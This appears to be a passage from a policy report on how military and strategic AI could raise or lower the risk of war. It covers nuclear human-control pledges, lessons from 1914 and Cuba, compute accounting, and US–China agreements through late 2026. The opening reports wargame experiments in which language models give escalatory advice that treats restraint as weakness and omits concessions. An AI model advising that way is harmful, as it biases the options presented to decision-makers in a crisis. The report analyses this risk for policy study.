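With only 21 games, a few different results would change the percentages substantially, and newer models have since replaced all three. More importantly, governments differ from language models because they have rival departments, allies, and officials who would die in the war they were discussing. Payne says that nobody proposes to let these systems make nuclear decisions. The experiments are better evidence of the advice a leader might get from a model than of how a state would act. If a model's advice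 tends to treat a rival's restraint as weakness, or never includes a concession, an official who asks it for options during a crisis will be choosing from a biased list.

### Promises of human control

Several governments have said that people will decide whether to use nuclear weapons. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France promised to keep people involved in all actions critical to informing and carrying out that decision. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Russia joined neither statement. In the defence authorization act for 2025, Congress made it American policy that AI should not compromise the requirement for positive human action in carrying out a president's nuclear orders.

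The Trump administration has since revoked Biden's National Security Memorandum 25, of October 2024, which came with a framework that barred agencies from using AI to remove people from the steps that inform or carry out a nuclear decision. The senators who wrote about the Chinese ship also criticized this revocation. The act of Congress still stands, so the revocation doesn't allow a machine to launch American missiles, but it leaves fewer written rules about the analysis that reaches a president before a decision.

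The promises are worth having and probably easy to keep, because few leaders want to give up the most important decision they could make. The main reason they might is fear of a strike that kills the leadership first, which is why the Soviet Union built Perimeter. A government might also automate to frighten its rival. Payne cites experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) which suggest that people find a nuclear threat more credible when an automated system backs it, because the system reduces human control. But the government would then be unable to stop after a false alarm.

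Outsiders cannot verify a promise to keep humans in control of nuclear launches. An inspector might count missiles, but could not tell from the silo how much of the launch order came from software. The agreement between Biden and Xi also covers only the final decision, so a president who ordered a launch after reading a false report would not have broken it.

Most crises would also begin well below the nuclear level, where the rules are looser, and a conventional attack on a warship or a radar could be the first step in a larger war. Delegation in conventional war is already in dispute. The three senators accuse the Pentagon of harassing a leading American AI company because it was reluctant to let the military use its products in fully autonomous lethal operations.

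### Whether wars start by accident

Many historians doubt that accidents cause wars. Geoffrey Blainey argued in *The Causes of War* (1973) that leaders intend to go to war, though they often don't intend the war to be as long or bloody as it becomes. Michael Howard wrote a decade later that he had yet to find an accidental war in the historical record. A malfunction or a reckless pilot can cause an incident, but a government then has to decide whether to fight over it, and governments usually decide not to. In 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American spy plane and the Chinese pilot died. China held the American crew for 11 days before releasing them. In 2022 India accidentally fired a cruise missile into Pakistan, its nuclear-armed rival, and Pakistan responded with a protest.

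This is a strong argument against the idea that a war could start without any government choosing it, but a much weaker one against the danger of false alarms. A government that attacked because it believed a false warning would be choosing war deliberately, and historians would call the result a misjudgement or a preemptive war, even though the false warning had caused it.

Even if each incident is unlikely to lead to war, the overall risk also grows as incidents become more common. Suppose that one serious incident in 200 leads to war. With two incidents a year, the annual risk is 1 per cent. If AI raises the number to ten a year, the risk is about 5 per cent. If haste also makes each incident more dangerous, so that one in 50 leads to war, the risk is about 18 per cent. We can't tell from the historical record which of these figures is closest. Payne points out that nuclear weapons have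 existed for only 80 years, and that we can observe only crises that ended without nuclear use.

In the reassuring cases, leaders also had time. During the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, President Kennedy and his advisers agreed on 23 October that if a Soviet missile brought down an American reconnaissance plane over Cuba, the United States would attack the site that had fired it. Four days later a Soviet crew shot down a U-2 without permission from Moscow, killing its pilot. The air force was ready to attack the site, but Kennedy decided to wait, and the next day the Soviet Union agreed to remove its missiles from Cuba. A machine authorized to apply the 23 October rule would have attacked the site.

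## Which features of AI deployment raise or lower the risk of escalation

Kennedy was able to wait after the loss of the U-2 partly because the United States could still have retaliated if he had misjudged Soviet intentions. Waiting would have been much harder for a president whose missiles and submarines were vulnerable to attack. The danger of an AI error, or of a rival's lead in AI, likewise depends on the conditions in which it occurs. Governments can influence most of these conditions, but some changes that make a preemptive attack less likely make a preventive one more likely.

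### What would survive an attack

A secure second strike is the safeguard with the most evidence behind it. In Schelling's model, it raised the threshold at which a government would strike first from a one-in-three chance of being attacked to five in six. The long peace between the superpowers during the Cold War fits this reasoning, but it is a single case with many possible causes. AI would weaken the safeguard if it let one side find the other's submarines and missile trucks, or if the other side merely came to believe that it could.

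Data centres are different because their owner can retaliate without them, at least until they run its defences. Dispersing and protecting them lowers the chance that an attack will stop the programme. In the earlier example of a state that feared subjugation as much as general war, missile strikes had a 40 per cent chance of stopping the rival, with an expected benefit of 60 against a loss of 35. If the rival spread its work over more sites and the chance fell to 20 per cent, the benefit would be 30, less than the loss, and the strikes would no longer be worthwhile. But new sites take years to build, and a state considering an attack can see its chance of stopping the programme disappearing as they go up.

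In 1914 the main armies were fairly safe from sudden attack because their staffs had placed the assembly areas well back from the frontier. Liège was an exception, and that one exposed railway junction made the whole German plan more urgent.

### How visible progress is

A government can only estimate how capable a rival's AI is. The political scientist Sarah Kreps, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, considers this uncertainty more dangerous than AGI itself. She calls the years before AGI the "pre-AGI zone", in which governments have to guess what their rivals can do and what they would fight over. She compares it to 1945–1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union knew little about each other's capabilities and intentions and went through crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba.

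A faster race would shorten this period. Kreps argues that governments would be less likely to miscalculate if they could also follow one another's progress. Rivals could keep their estimates up to date without open laboratories, she suggests, by using published test results, the size of training runs and data centres' electricity use. She expects governments to use AGI, once it exists, to simulate how a blockade or sanctions might escalate. Rivals that ran similar simulations might at least agree on the likely consequences.

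Miles Brundage, in the same collection, thinks speed makes the race dangerous. Companies and governments in a hurry neglect safety and security. Cold War deterrence became fairly stable only after years of diplomacy, contacts between the two militaries and work on strategic theory. Brundage thinks AI could transform the balance of power between states in weeks or months, and that a government that believes it has only that long to act may strike on incomplete information.

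In 2025 Kreps assumed that full AGI was 15 to 30 years away, which now looks too long, while Brundage's forecast was 2027. A race that seems fast to Kreps might therefore seem slow to Brundage.

They also disagree about how much racing raises the danger in each year. If the chance of war in the pre-AGI zone is 2 per cent a year, the total risk is 33 per cent over 20 years but only 10 per cent over five. But if racing to finish in five years raises the annual chance to 8 per cent, the total is 34 per cent, about the same as over 20 years at the slower pace. Kreps is right only if going four times as fast makes each year less than about four times as dangerous.

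Speed also makes information go out of date. A three-month-old report misses a gain of about a fifth if a rival's capabilities double every year, and a full doubling if they double every three months. This makes Kreps's case for visibility stronger than her case for speed. She admits that visibility is hard to get, because a state that opens up while its rival stays secret may put itself at a disadvantage. Her hope that AI will clear up misunderstandings is also hard to reconcile with the case of the Chinese ship, in which a chatbot helped create one.

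### Why visibility can also provoke an attack

In 1914 French and Russian leaders hurried because they feared secret preparations, and better information would have helped them. But the German general staff already knew a good deal about Russia's plans for a larger army and new railways, and this was why it feared how strong Russia would be by 1917.

Information about a rival's AI could raise or lower the risk of escalation. Suppose a rival has a 10 per cent chance of reaching AGI in any given year, and a government would attack if it thought the chance for the coming year was above 30 per cent. A government that can't see the rival's progress keeps its estimate at 10 per cent and never attacks, while one that can see everything attacks just before the breakthrough.

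A more fearful government, which would attack at anything above 5 per cent, does the opposite. It attacks at once if it has no information, but with full information it waits until the breakthrough is near, which takes about nine years on average. Visibility therefore delays an attack by the most frightened governments but gives calmer ones a deadline to act. Unless the two sides use the extra time to protect their forces or reach an agreement, the attack is only postponed.

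The Cold War offers some evidence of this double effect. In 1961 satellite photographs showed American officials that the Soviet Union had far fewer long-range missiles than they had feared. The discovery relieved them, but it also exposed Soviet weakness, and many historians think Khrushchev sent missiles to Cuba the next year partly to compensate.

### How long and how steady a lead is

A country that has stayed six months behind the leader for years has had time to get used to its position. If the lead suddenly widens, the country behind has a motive for a preventive strike, and if the lead is about to disappear, the leader has one. An AI race could repeat the uneven bursts of arming before 1914 if each new generation of chips or models put a different country ahead.

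The political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also writing in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, expect the major powers to reach each milestone at nearly the same time. They add that a state with a temporary lead would be less tempted to take dramatic action because it would not know how large the lead was or how long it would last. This is plausible for the leader, but a frightened follower might respond to the same uncertainty by assuming that the lead is large and lasting.

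A lead may also be worth less than it seems. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) argues that accidents and misuse will reduce the benefits of advanced AI, so a country that adopts it later but manages the risks better could end up gaining more. Suppose the first country gains 10 a year from advanced AI but loses 6 to accidents, cyberattacks and other disruption. A second country starts two years later, gains the same 10 and loses only 4. Its total net gain matches the first country's six years after the first country started, and is larger from then on. A government that believed this would have less reason to attack a rival for being first. The argument fails if the leader can use its two years to dominate everyone else, a possibility Jackson sets aside to look at less extreme outcomes.

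There is strong historical evidence that declining powers consider preventive war, but little evidence that a lead in AI shifts the balance of power quickly enough to cause one.

### Whether a deployment can be paused or reversed

Germany had no plan for mobilizing and then waiting, so it was at war with Russia two days after Russia decided on full mobilization. If the German army could have mobilized and waited on its own side of the border, diplomats would have had more time to negotiate an Austrian halt in Belgrade.

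AI training and deployment are often easier to stop than an army on the move. OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks in August 2026. A government could likewise switch off a targeting system during negotiations. But it can't recall a model's files once other people have copied them, and switching a system off becomes risky when air defences or power grids depend on it.

It helps in a crisis if leaders can reverse what they have done, but a pause in AI development that is easy to end does little to reassure a rival. If a government can restart a halted training run overnight, the rival is hardly any safer than before. The rival fears that the stronger side will change its mind, and solving this commitment problem requires a step that leaders can't reverse.

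Brundage suggests that one way to make a promise binding is to build a remote off-switch into advanced chips, for use if a state broke an agreement or refused inspections. But whoever held the switch could also use it on the first day of a war. A Chinese government that put such chips in its air defences would give the United States the means to carry out a disarming strike, so off-switches seem suitable only for civilian computing.

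### Whether military and civilian uses can be told apart

Vaynman and Volpe place AI in what they call a "dead zone" for arms control. Its military and civilian uses look alike, so to tell them apart, inspectors would need to see code, training data and how armed forces use the systems. States want to hide all of these. Nuclear inspections were easier to accept because a visit to a power station reveals little about a country's tanks and aircraft.

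AI can also make other weapons harder to recognize. A warship without a crew needs no cabins or life-support systems, so a cargo vessel with AI navigation and added missile launchers could pass for an ordinary merchant ship. Naval officers in a crisis would then have to treat every nearby cargo ship as a possible threat.

Governments can create a visible difference between military and civilian equipment, sometimes without meaning to. In the 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union deployed nuclear missiles and space rockets in much the same way. By the 1970s they had moved the missiles into remote underground silos to protect them, while the space rockets stayed above ground, which also made it easy for inspectors to tell the two apart.

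Vaynman and Volpe want military AI to run on separate hardware for a similar reason. But an attacker could then tell which data centres to target, and would no longer fear cutting off hospitals and banks, which might have made it hesitate.

In 1914, a call-up of reservists was clearly military, but it was hard to tell whether an army was mobilizing to defend itself or to attack. Even if military AI ran on separate hardware from civilian AI, rivals would still have trouble telling whether it was meant for defense or attack.

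### How much authority machines have

On 6 May 2010, automated trading helped push American share prices down sharply within minutes, before most of them recovered. Brundage fears a similar "flash war", in which automated forces on both sides react to each other faster than leaders can understand what is happening. A single authority could require stock exchanges to halt trading after a sudden fall, but to halt a flash war, two enemies would have to stop their machines at about the same time, and each would worry that the other's were still running.

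Like delegation to machines, the standing order to attack Liège required no further decision once mobilization began. However, the people who ordered mobilization knew, or could have found out, what would follow. The evidence for flash wars is weak because none has happened, but the history of wars between human armies isn't very reassuring about forces that can act in seconds.

### How fast capabilities spread

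If AI spreads quickly, no lead lasts long, and a state that is behind has less reason to fear domination. But rapid spread also gives more people access to dangerous tools. Fearon, who doubts that AGI could disarm a nuclear power, worries more about individuals and small groups using AGI to make biological or chemical weapons. If an unknown group released a pathogen during a crisis over Taiwan, Washington and Beijing might each suspect the other.

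Brundage suggests that both countries might gain if each protected its best models from theft, just as each prefers the other's nuclear weapons to be secure. This would keep the models away from terrorists, but the country that is behind would lose its easiest way to catch up.

Before 1914, the spread of similar weapons and offensive plans made every great power more afraid. Wide access to AI would probably make states less afraid if it mainly helped them defend themselves, but there is too little evidence to say whether it will mainly help defense.

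| Feature | Fear of surprise attack | Motive for preventive attack | Counterpart in 1914 | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear forces can survive an attack | Much lower | Lower once the forces are in place | Assembly areas far from the frontier | Fairly strong |
| Data centres can survive an attack | Lower if they run military systems | Lower in the end, but higher during construction | Liège, which was exposed | Mostly theory |
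| Rivals can see each other's progress | Lower | Lower at first, higher near a breakthrough | Secret preparations; Russia's army programme | Moderate |
| The lead is large or changes quickly | Higher if it threatens nuclear forces | Higher | Russia's expected strength in 1917 | Strong for the motive, thin for AI |
| Leaders can pause or reverse a deployment | Lower | Little change, since the pause can end | German mobilization, which could not wait | Good for 1914, thin for AI |
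| Military AI looks different from civilian AI | Lower | Little change | Call-ups of reservists, clearly military but unclear in purpose | Moderate for other weapons, none for AI |
| Machines have more authority | Higher | Little change | The standing order to attack Liège | Weak |
| Capabilities spread quickly | Lower between equals, higher if unknown groups attack | Lower | Weapons and plans that every power shared | Weak |

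### Protection, threats and reassurance

Karl Mueller, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, describes three strategies a state can use to avert a preventive attack on its AI programme. It can "protect and preempt" by hiding, hardening or duplicating its data centres, and may also attack the forces that threaten them. It can "threaten and respond" by promising retaliation. Or it can "reassure and reward" by making peace more attractive to the rival, for example by sharing technology.

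Protection works best when an attack is expensive. If hacking a laboratory costs almost nothing, a rival has little reason not to try, even when success is very unlikely. The defender also has to pay for defenses in advance, while the attacker can look for whatever is left exposed. The preemptive part of the strategy could start the war that the protective part is meant to prevent, as Mueller himself warns.

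Threats are more useful against missile strikes, which the victim could easily trace, than against sabotage. In the earlier table, covert sabotage brought a net gain of 12.5 to a state that thought subjugation as bad as general war. A punishment of 50 would cancel that gain only if the victim had at least a one in four chance of identifying the saboteur. Mueller therefore thinks better methods of tracing attacks are clearly worth having. They also pose no threat to anyone who doesn't attack.

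Reassurance most directly addresses a preventive motive, because it makes the future look less frightening to the state that is behind. Mueller cites the example of Japan in 1941, whose leaders started a disastrous war out of desperation about the alternative. But a state that reassures a rival by sharing its technology can stop sharing whenever it likes. And if it leaves its data centres exposed to reassure the rival, it can't also protect them fully.

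Mueller advises the leading country not to oversell what AGI will do for its armed forces, since beliefs about AGI drive the motive to attack. This is easy in principle, but the American government would have trouble doing it even if it wanted to, because companies attract investment by making such claims.

Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose protective measures in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*. They want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and to prepare ways of countering a rival's new AI-enabled weapons. Their strategy is meant neither to win the race nor to slow it. Mazarr's similar plan, "Resilient Equilibrium", adds formal promises by the United States and China not to attack each other's AI programmes, and enough investment to keep the United States from falling far behind.

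If these plans worked, each side would gain less by attacking and lose less by coming second, but the plans would do little to slow careless deployment. The new countermeasures could also alarm a rival, because a missile defence that protects a country from attack would also help it attack first and block the rival's retaliation. Both plans need time to prepare. Mazarr expects gradual progress, which would leave enough time, but Brundage's timetable would leave very little.

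### A cartel of leading states and companies

Vaynman and Volpe propose that the leading states and companies form an "AI cartel" to set standards that make military AI recognizable, because they don't think inspectors could verify a treaty that limited AI itself. Members might require military systems to carry a technical watermark, run on distinct hardware or follow special safety procedures. Companies would have reasons to join, since members could charge governments more, keep access to valuable markets and get help with the cost of compliance.

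The cartel could make cheating harder, though not impossible. The precedent is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most countries accept inspections of their nuclear facilities. Iran had more trouble hiding its nuclear work because it had already accepted the treaty's safeguards.

The watermark proposal would help most in a crisis, when an officer needs to know whether a drone or a ship is a weapon. It would do much less to reduce the motive for a preventive strike. Even if a company training a superintelligent model for commercial use followed every rule about military hardware, China would still fear what the American government might do with the model. The state that most wanted to disguise a weapon would also have the strongest reason to leave out the watermark.

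### Promises by the state in the lead

*Demonstrating Restraint* addresses this fear of what the leader might do by considering how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not use AI to threaten their survival, even if it gained the power to do so. The United States could make public promises that would be embarrassing to break, or take steps that made such a threat very difficult to carry out. One option is to write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the specifications that govern how its AI models behave.

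Such promises may not hold. The penalty for breaking one, such as damage to America's reputation, may look large today but small to a government that has gained overwhelming power, and the leaders who made the promise may leave office or change their minds. Even a promise the American government keeps might not be enough, because foreign governments may not distinguish between that government and American companies. Chinese military researchers treated AlphaGo, the Go-playing program from Google DeepMind, as a sign of American state power.

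These problems are serious if a rival is certain that the United States is about to gain a decisive strategic advantage, but they matter less if the rival has doubts. Suppose Chinese leaders think there is an 80 per cent chance that such an advantage is possible, an 80 per cent chance that the United States will get it if so, and an 80 per cent chance that it would then use it to subjugate China. They would then put the chance of subjugation at 51 per cent. If American restraint halved only the last of the three figures, their estimate would fall to 26 per cent.

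In the earlier table, with subjugation as bad as general war, missile strikes were worthwhile only if the chance of subjugation was above 29 per cent, so a partly convincing promise would be enough to prevent them. Open cyberattacks and covert sabotage would still be worthwhile, because their thresholds are lower, at 20 per cent and about 8 per cent. Restraint seems better at preventing the most dangerous attacks than at ending hostilities altogether.

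### Advance notice and accounting for computing power

The confidence-building measures Brundage suggests include joint safety research, visits to laboratories, and advance notice of major model releases or jumps in capability. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1988 to notify each other of long-range missile launches, so that neither would mistake a test for an attack. Notice of a model's release could likewise keep a rival from being surprised by a sudden rise in cyber activity or a new military tool.

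A company can use a model inside its own laboratories long before releasing it, and an intelligence explosion would begin there. Notice of releases alone would therefore come too late to reassure a rival that one had not begun. Notice of large training runs would come earlier, but a frightened rival could also use it to work out how long it had left to interfere.

Brundage also wants states to account for their computing power. Each chip can do a limited number of calculations per second, and few companies can make the best chips. If inspectors know how many chips a country has and what most of them are doing, they can work out how much computing power is unaccounted for, which Brundage calls "dark compute".

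Suppose a country has a million advanced chips, inspectors can account for 95 per cent of them, and training a leading model takes 100,000 chips for three months. The 50,000 chips unaccounted for could train the same model in six months. Better algorithms that halved the computing needed would cut that to three. A limit on unaccounted-for chips that is safe this year may therefore be too loose next year, and inspectors would have to keep lowering it.

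Countries can also hide computing power. One country can run a data centre in another, and Chinese companies have reportedly flown suitcases of hard drives abroad to get around American restrictions on chips. From the outside, a data centre doing military work may look the same as one doing civilian work. Brundage hopes that chips with special security features could make it possible to verify how they are used without revealing trade secrets, but this would need much more research.

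An agreement of this kind would make progress much more visible and give earlier warning of a secret project. It would also give each side a fairly complete map of the other's data centres, which would help an attacker. For extreme violations, Brundage would allow a coalition to threaten military action. He distinguishes this from a preemptive strike because the coalition would be enforcing known rules. This does differ from MAIM, which has no agreed rules, but a government that believed a false report of cheating could still attack an innocent country.

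### What governments had agreed by December 2026

The main agreement between the United States and China came from President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September 2026. *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (CBS News, 2026) reports that the two governments agreed to create a channel for handling AI incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications. They also set up a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, which was due to meet by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026).

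The American name for these talks, the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", is misleading because it does not mean that the two countries have agreed to negotiate limits on superintelligence. The White House chose it because President Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence" and prefers "super intelligence", as *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) explains. The Chinese government calls the same talks the China-U.S. AI Dialogue.

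The incident channel could make false alarms less dangerous by letting one government ask the other about a suspicious event or admit an accident. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline only after the Cuban Missile Crisis had shown they needed one. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) therefore recommends that the United States and China start talking regularly before a crisis.

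In the case of the Chinese ship, however, American officers would have had no reason to use a channel for AI incidents. They had time to ask Beijing about the cargo, but they didn't know that AI had anything to do with the report until shortly before the planned boarding. The work on military crisis communications might have helped more, though no telephone line would be fast enough for a flash war.

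Xi and Trump disagree about rules for AI. In Washington, Xi said that AI must develop under human control, while Trump has repeatedly dismissed fears that it threatens humanity (*China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’*, 2026). When they met again in Shenzhen in November, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation and Xi repeated his call for human control (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). China gives up little by taking Xi's position as long as it makes no commitments that outsiders can check.

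Governments have also tried wider agreements. In November 2023, at a summit in Britain, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed the Bletchley Declaration, warning that the most advanced AI could cause catastrophic harm. They called for more openness from developers and better tools for safety testing, which could make progress somewhat more visible. But the declaration set no binding limits, so it does little to restrain the rivalry between the United States and China.

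Britain wants the G20, the group of large economies that includes both countries, to go further when Britain takes over its presidency in 2027. According to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), Andy Burnham called on 30 November for a "Manchester Compact" with four guardrails. People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks. AI should serve purposes such as science and medicine, and be kept from bad actors.

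The compact's guardrail on stepping in would limit delegation and make it easier to stop a deployment. Reporting and independent checks would make progress more visible, and keeping AI from bad actors would slow its spread. The compact would not protect anyone's nuclear forces or data centres, narrow the American lead, or separate military from civilian AI. It is a civilian safety agreement, so it might not apply to armed forces.

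Its technical basis is also uncertain. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports that Britain's AI Security Institute sees "significant limitations" in current safety methods and has no reliable proof that they will work for more powerful systems. A government could sign in good faith a promise to control AI and still be unable to keep it.

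In *How the UK should push for safer AI*, Krasodomski (2026) argues that the British effort needs both the United States and China. Xi's language in Washington and Shenzhen is close to Burnham's, but if China joined a compact and the United States refused, the leading AI companies would be outside it. Burnham made his appeal less than two weeks after Trump spoke in Shenzhen against regulation.
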